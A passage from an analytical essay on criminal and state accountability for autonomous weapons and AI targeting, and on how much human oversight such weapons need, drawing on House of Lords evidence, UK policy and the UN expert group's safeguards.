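Scharf and Bazzy propose to adapt command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. They would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate", and its developers and the officials who bought it as commanders in practice. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled militants. They argue that whoever sets the threshold for such a score can influence an attack as much as an officer in the field can.

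This would cover two cases that Winter's approach misses: a lawful campaign and a merely careless programmer. But it stretches the idea of a commander considerably. Crootof had already pointed out in *War Torts* (2016) that the doctrine requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a machine can't commit one. The doctrine also requires a superior with real power to prevent or punish the crime. A programmer who delivered the code a year before the attack usually has no such power.

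Scharf and Bazzy also propose accessory liability, based on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court found that he had knowingly contributed to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. Unlike joint criminal enterprise III, this form of liability is in the Rome Statute. It would probably make the programmer in the valley an accessory to the expulsion. Holding the programmer liable for the killings would be harder, because a contributor must know that the group intends the crime. In a lawful campaign there would again be no criminal group to assist.

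Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, takes a more direct approach and considers when programmers might themselves be perpetrators. The test is whether the programmer could foresee a risk and had a duty as part of the job to prevent it. A badly designed recognition system could meet this test, but enemy jamming or another team's mislabelled data often would not.

This approach fits the programmer who hides the test results much better than Winter's theory does. That programmer knew about the risk, and dealing with it was part of the job. The prosecutor wouldn't need to prove that there was a criminal campaign or that a commander was guilty. Winter dismissed direct guilt mainly because programmers rarely want to kill civilians, but someone can be reckless without wanting that. Bo accepts that simple negligence isn't enough for a war crime, so a programmer who carelessly failed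 to notice the fault would not commit one. Bo also accepts that lawyers still dispute whether recklessness is enough at the International Criminal Court.

Heller, who co-wrote *Beyond the Ban*, thinks this kind of gap may be tolerable. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank isn't a war criminal either, so in his view autonomous weapons create a problem only if they widen the existing gap. Bo replies in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that states shouldn't treat the existing gap as inevitable. Mistakes often come from a series of decisions by commanders, analysts and programmers, each of whom can blame somebody else.

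Bo also warns against simply blaming the nearest person. In some aviation accidents, investigators blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI targeting, so all these theories remain untested. Bo expects future cases to depend more on failures to supervise and on the risks people could foresee.

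Crootof considers the hardest case, in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. In one of her examples, an autonomous weapon built to attack enemy warships sinks a cruise ship. She would reserve criminal law for people who act wilfully and make the state pay for serious violations by its weapons, whether or not anyone was at fault. She calls these violations "war torts", after tort law, the branch of domestic law that compensates people for accidents and other civil wrongs.

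Her proposal avoids most of the problems in Winter's. Victims wouldn't have to identify who wrote the faulty code or prove what that person knew, and they would receive money, which they might not get from a programmer's conviction. A state that had to pay for every unlawful killing would also have a reason to test its weapons properly, which would meet Winter's concern about enforcement. But a state can pay compensation without anyone being condemned, and a rich state might treat it as a cost of war. A programmer who knowingly concealed a lethal fault should still face a criminal trial.

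States have paid compensation before. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled as a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, where the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault.

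## How much human oversight is enough?

The officers of the *Vincennes* themselves decided to fire, so a person in charge doesn't guarantee a lawful attack. Winter still thinks autonomous weapons are safest under constant human oversight, meaning a person can supervise the weapon, intervene in what it does and switch it off. He argued for human control before a House of Lords inquiry in 2023 and made a more exact proposal in his 2026 JURIST commentary.

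### Evidence to the House of Lords

The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in weapon systems on 31 January 2023. Newcastle Law School says Winter took part in an oral evidence session that February and submitted written evidence. By the school's account, he argued that AI could recognise images but lacked the reasoning to tell combatants from civilians or to judge how much collateral damage was acceptable. He called for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons and for global standards.

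The parliamentary record doesn't confirm that Winter gave oral evidence. The AI in Weapon Systems Committee (2023) met in private on 9 and 23 February. It didn't publish its call for evidence until 6 March, according to Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems*. It held its first public evidence session on 23 March, and the transcripts in its *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) number the questions from 1, starting that day. Winter isn't among the witnesses at that session or at the twelve that followed up to 7 September. He may have spoken at a private meeting, or the school may have the details wrong.

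Winter's written evidence was one of nearly 70 submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), and the committee also heard 35 witnesses in person. Newcastle credits him with influencing four recommendations in the committee's report, published on 1 December 2023. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) quotes and answers each recommendation.

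| Subject | What the committee recommended | How the government replied |
|---|---|---|
| UK leadership | Lead efforts to agree an international instrument on autonomous weapons quickly | Existing law is an effective framework, but Britain will stay active in the UN talks |
| Nuclear command | Lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications | Humans will always keep political control of British nuclear weapons, but no promise to seek a prohibition |
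| Definition | Adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Human control | Build it in at every stage, from design to deployment | Accepted, in a form that depends on the context |

Newcastle is right that the committee made recommendations on all four subjects. It is much harder to show that Winter was the reason.

Winter's strongest claim to have influenced the committee concerns its definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon, which is close to the American definition he adopted in 2018. But the committee had planned to ask about a common definition at its first public session, and other witnesses pressed for one. In the Lords debate on the report, recorded in Hansard (2024), the committee member Lord Browne cited two of them, Stuart Russell and Professor Taddeo. Taddeo had warned that unscrupulous states could exploit the lack of a clear definition to develop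 autonomous weapons without describing them as such. Winter had made much the same complaint about Britain's 2017 definition.

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee held a separate session on nuclear weapons with James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen and Christopher King of the UN's disarmament office. Human control throughout a weapon's life was already British policy, since the government had described it in papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2020. Newcastle doesn't quote any passage in which the committee credits Winter. He was one of many who argued for positions that the committee adopted, and nothing in the briefing shows that he changed its mind.

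### The British government's position

The government refused to define autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It called this a threat to British defence interests, particularly with Russia at war in Ukraine. It also objected that the committee's wording could cover a system capable of acting autonomously even if its users never let it.

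The UK Government promised "context-appropriate human involvement". It expects to allow more autonomy in a battle at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a crowded city. People can be involved before an attack, by writing policy, testing the system and training its operators; during an operation, by setting the system's parameters and monitoring it; or afterwards, by investigating what happened. This approach makes sense for managing a weapon over many years, but a weapon could have a great deal of this involvement and still fire with nobody watching.

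Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, gave the response "two cheers so far" in the debate. He welcomed the promise of human control and the government's acceptance that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. He regretted that the government had refused a definition and had not committed to an international instrument. Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that a minister in the next government took a similar position in June 2025, telling the Commons that Britain was taking part in the international talks and would comply with international humanitarian law.

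Winter has also written a book chapter about British policy, *The UK Approach to the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Systems* (2026). Its subtitle speaks of "diluting" human oversight, so he evidently thinks the UK now requires less of it, but his reasons are not yet public. Newcastle's research archive lists the chapter as in press, with the text under embargo until Routledge publishes the book.

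### Five safeguards and the power to intervene

In his JURIST commentary, Winter starts from a summary that the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts issued in April 2026. The Group is the UN forum in which states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As Winter quotes the summary, the chair called on states to adopt five safeguards:

1. Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control.
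2. Ensure that people can adequately anticipate and control its effects.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its own mission.
4. Ensure that people can deactivate it in time.
5. Limit it to a defined area.

Winter thinks these safeguards would keep a weapon on "a sufficiently tight leash", but he would also let a human operator intervene, as a further guard against errors.

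An officer could answer for the launch of the weapon that hunts for fuel stores, and tests could give a fair idea of what it would do. Its software could stop it from adding lorries to its targets or leaving the district, and it could have an off switch. It would then meet all five conditions, but it could still fire at a depot while a farmer was standing beside the tanks. A person watching through its camera could cancel that attack and let the mission continue.

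Testing may also miss dangerous behaviour, which strengthens Winter's case. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that there was no clearly proven method for testing systems that adapt. The same test may give different results each time, and a weapon may behave differently outside the test range. Commanders who can't fully predict a weapon's effects have more reason to keep watching it.

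Winter is less clear about how much control the operator should have. He takes a range of options from a survey by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University. At the weaker end, a person can cancel, suspend or modify an attack. At the stricter end, the weapon is under direct control and supervision "at all times". Winter prefers a stricter approach. He first describes this as supervision throughout the operation with the ability to intervene, but in his conclusion he says the safest option is always to keep the weapon under the operator's "direct control".

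A supervisor lets an autonomous weapon choose its target but can stop it, while someone in direct control chooses the target or at least approves it. An autonomous weapon under constant direct control would closely resemble the piloted drone that Winter contrasts it with. His proposal for supervision is easier to defend because it regulates autonomy without effectively abolishing it.

The authorities he cites also support human oversight but ask for less than constant direct control. The chair wants "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which has the same qualification as the British policy. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, want systems that require human input at "specific steps" in targeting. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee asked for effective supervision and "timely intervention and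 deactivation".

### Weapons that react faster than people

Winter cites two scholars who take a more permissive view. The legal scholar Tim McFarland finds no rule of international humanitarian law that necessarily prevents some reliance on machines. He adds that a weapon that can sense and respond to its surroundings may need much less direct human intervention. Shin-Shin Hua of the University of Cambridge considers autonomous weapons strong candidates to replace human operators because they can base decisions on large amounts of data.

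Winter replies that both are outside the mainstream of scholarly and diplomatic opinion. That doesn't answer McFarland, whose point is about the law itself. Winter's own approach in *Pillars not Principles* calls for a specific rule, but in 2026 he names none that requires constant control. The best candidate is probably the duty to take feasible precautions, which arguably requires a commander to have someone supervise the weapon if that is possible and would spare civilians. But supervision isn't feasible in some battles, because there isn't time for a person to decide.

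If a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes into view six kilometres from a warship, the crew have 20 seconds to identify and destroy it. If several missiles arrive together, nobody can approve each shot. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the committee that human reactions might be too slow for some kinds of fighting, such as air defence and air-to-air combat.

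Many Royal Navy ships already carry a gun system called Phalanx for this purpose. The crew can operate it manually or set it to find targets and fire by itself. Lord Hamilton, another committee member, described it in the Hansard debate and said he would be surprised if the navy wasn't using the automatic setting against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. He recalled that even Stop Killer Robots campaigners had told the committee that their objections didn't apply to Phalanx.

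This is a strong objection to direct control at all times, but it may not rule out supervision. A crew can decide when to turn on the automatic setting, watch the radar and switch the system off if an airliner approaches, without approving every shot. Constant direct control would probably be just as impractical for the Bullfrog, Winter's own example from 2026.

### Bias in machines and in their operators

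In 2020 Winter objected that machines lacked the judgement to distinguish lawful targets, and according to Newcastle he told the Lords much the same in 2023. In the JURIST commentary, his main reason for human supervision is that AI systems reproduce and amplify the biases of their training data and designers. He cites the State of Palestine's warning that a system might treat all men of military age as combatants. Other states had raised racial bias, and Winter worries that a weapon might identify someone as a combatant partly because of skin colour.

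With this change, his position depends less on machines reasoning poorly. A very capable system could still learn from records in which soldiers had wrongly labelled young men as fighters. That error also matters under the existing rule of distinction, because being a man of military age doesn't make someone a lawful target.

But bias is a weak reason for constant control if the operator is biased too. The states Winter quotes trace a machine's bias to people, who "consciously or unconsciously encode their own biases" into software. Suppose a weapon wrongly marks ten residents as fighters. A supervisor who judges them independently might stop eight of the attacks, while one who also tends to see young men as fighters might stop none.

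Operators also tend to trust a machine's output more than information from other sources, a habit known as automation bias. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns with Stop Killer Robots, told the Lords that eliminating it was a "pipe dream", according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*. Researchers had worked on the problem for a long time without finding a solution. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, described testing an algorithm that mistook a cat for a dog. When a peer said he had recently mistaken a dog for a cat, she replied that he hadn't shot it.

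Yusef's reply is a good argument for keeping a pause between recognising something and shooting at it, but the pause only helps if a supervisor has enough time and information to reject the machine's identification. Much of the work against bias also has to happen before anyone launches the weapon. The committee recommended continuous audits and independent certification of the systems' training data, where appropriate. An army could also measure whether a weapon misidentifies some groups of people more often than others, and refuse to use it if it does.

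The committee also wanted human control so that someone would be clearly accountable for each use of the weapon. That reason holds even if machines perform as well as people. But supervision helps only if the supervisor has a real chance to stop an unlawful attack. Otherwise, as Bo warned, the army could blame the nearest person.

### Control when the enemy jams the signal

Constant human control also has a military disadvantage. If a distant person must always be able to intervene, the weapon depends on a radio link that the enemy can disrupt. In 2020 Winter listed resistance to jamming as an advantage of autonomous weapons. Unlike a remotely operated drone, a weapon that needs no operator can keep working without that link. Boulanin likewise told the AI in Weapon Systems Committee that autonomous weapons could operate where an enemy had blocked communications.

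The weapon's designers then have to decide what it does when the link fails. If it holds fire or returns to base, it meets Winter's condition, but the enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. If it continues the attack, it keeps the advantage he identified in 2020, but nobody can stop it. He doesn't discuss this choice in 2026.

Requiring constant human supervision would limit some weapons more than others. Phalanx would lose little, because its operators are on the same ship. A long-range weapon sent against radars or warships could lose much of its value, and the supervision may do little to protect civilians if none are nearby. In a village, holding fire when the signal fails seems worth the military disadvantage, because a human supervisor may be the only one able to notice that the weapon has chosen the wrong target.

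### The UN talks

In 2020 Winter relied mainly on existing law, but by 2023 he was urging Britain to help create global standards. The change fits his demand for constant supervision, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution don't specify how closely a person must watch a weapon. The British government has stayed nearer to his earlier position and maintains that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible uses that worried the Lords.

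In late 2023, Britain joined other states in giving the Group of Governmental Experts a stronger mandate. The Group was to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025 "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a binding treaty or something weaker. Lord Hamilton told the Lords in 2024 that he was certain nothing would come of efforts to tighten the law.

By April 2026, the talks had produced the chair's list of safeguards, which Winter still described in July as the most concrete framework available. He presents it as the Group's own view, but a chair's summary doesn't by itself bind states or show that they all agree to it. The list's wording also leaves the main dispute open. Britain could accept "context-appropriate" control and still allow a weapon at sea to operate without constant supervision, while Winter would require a person to supervise it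 throughout.
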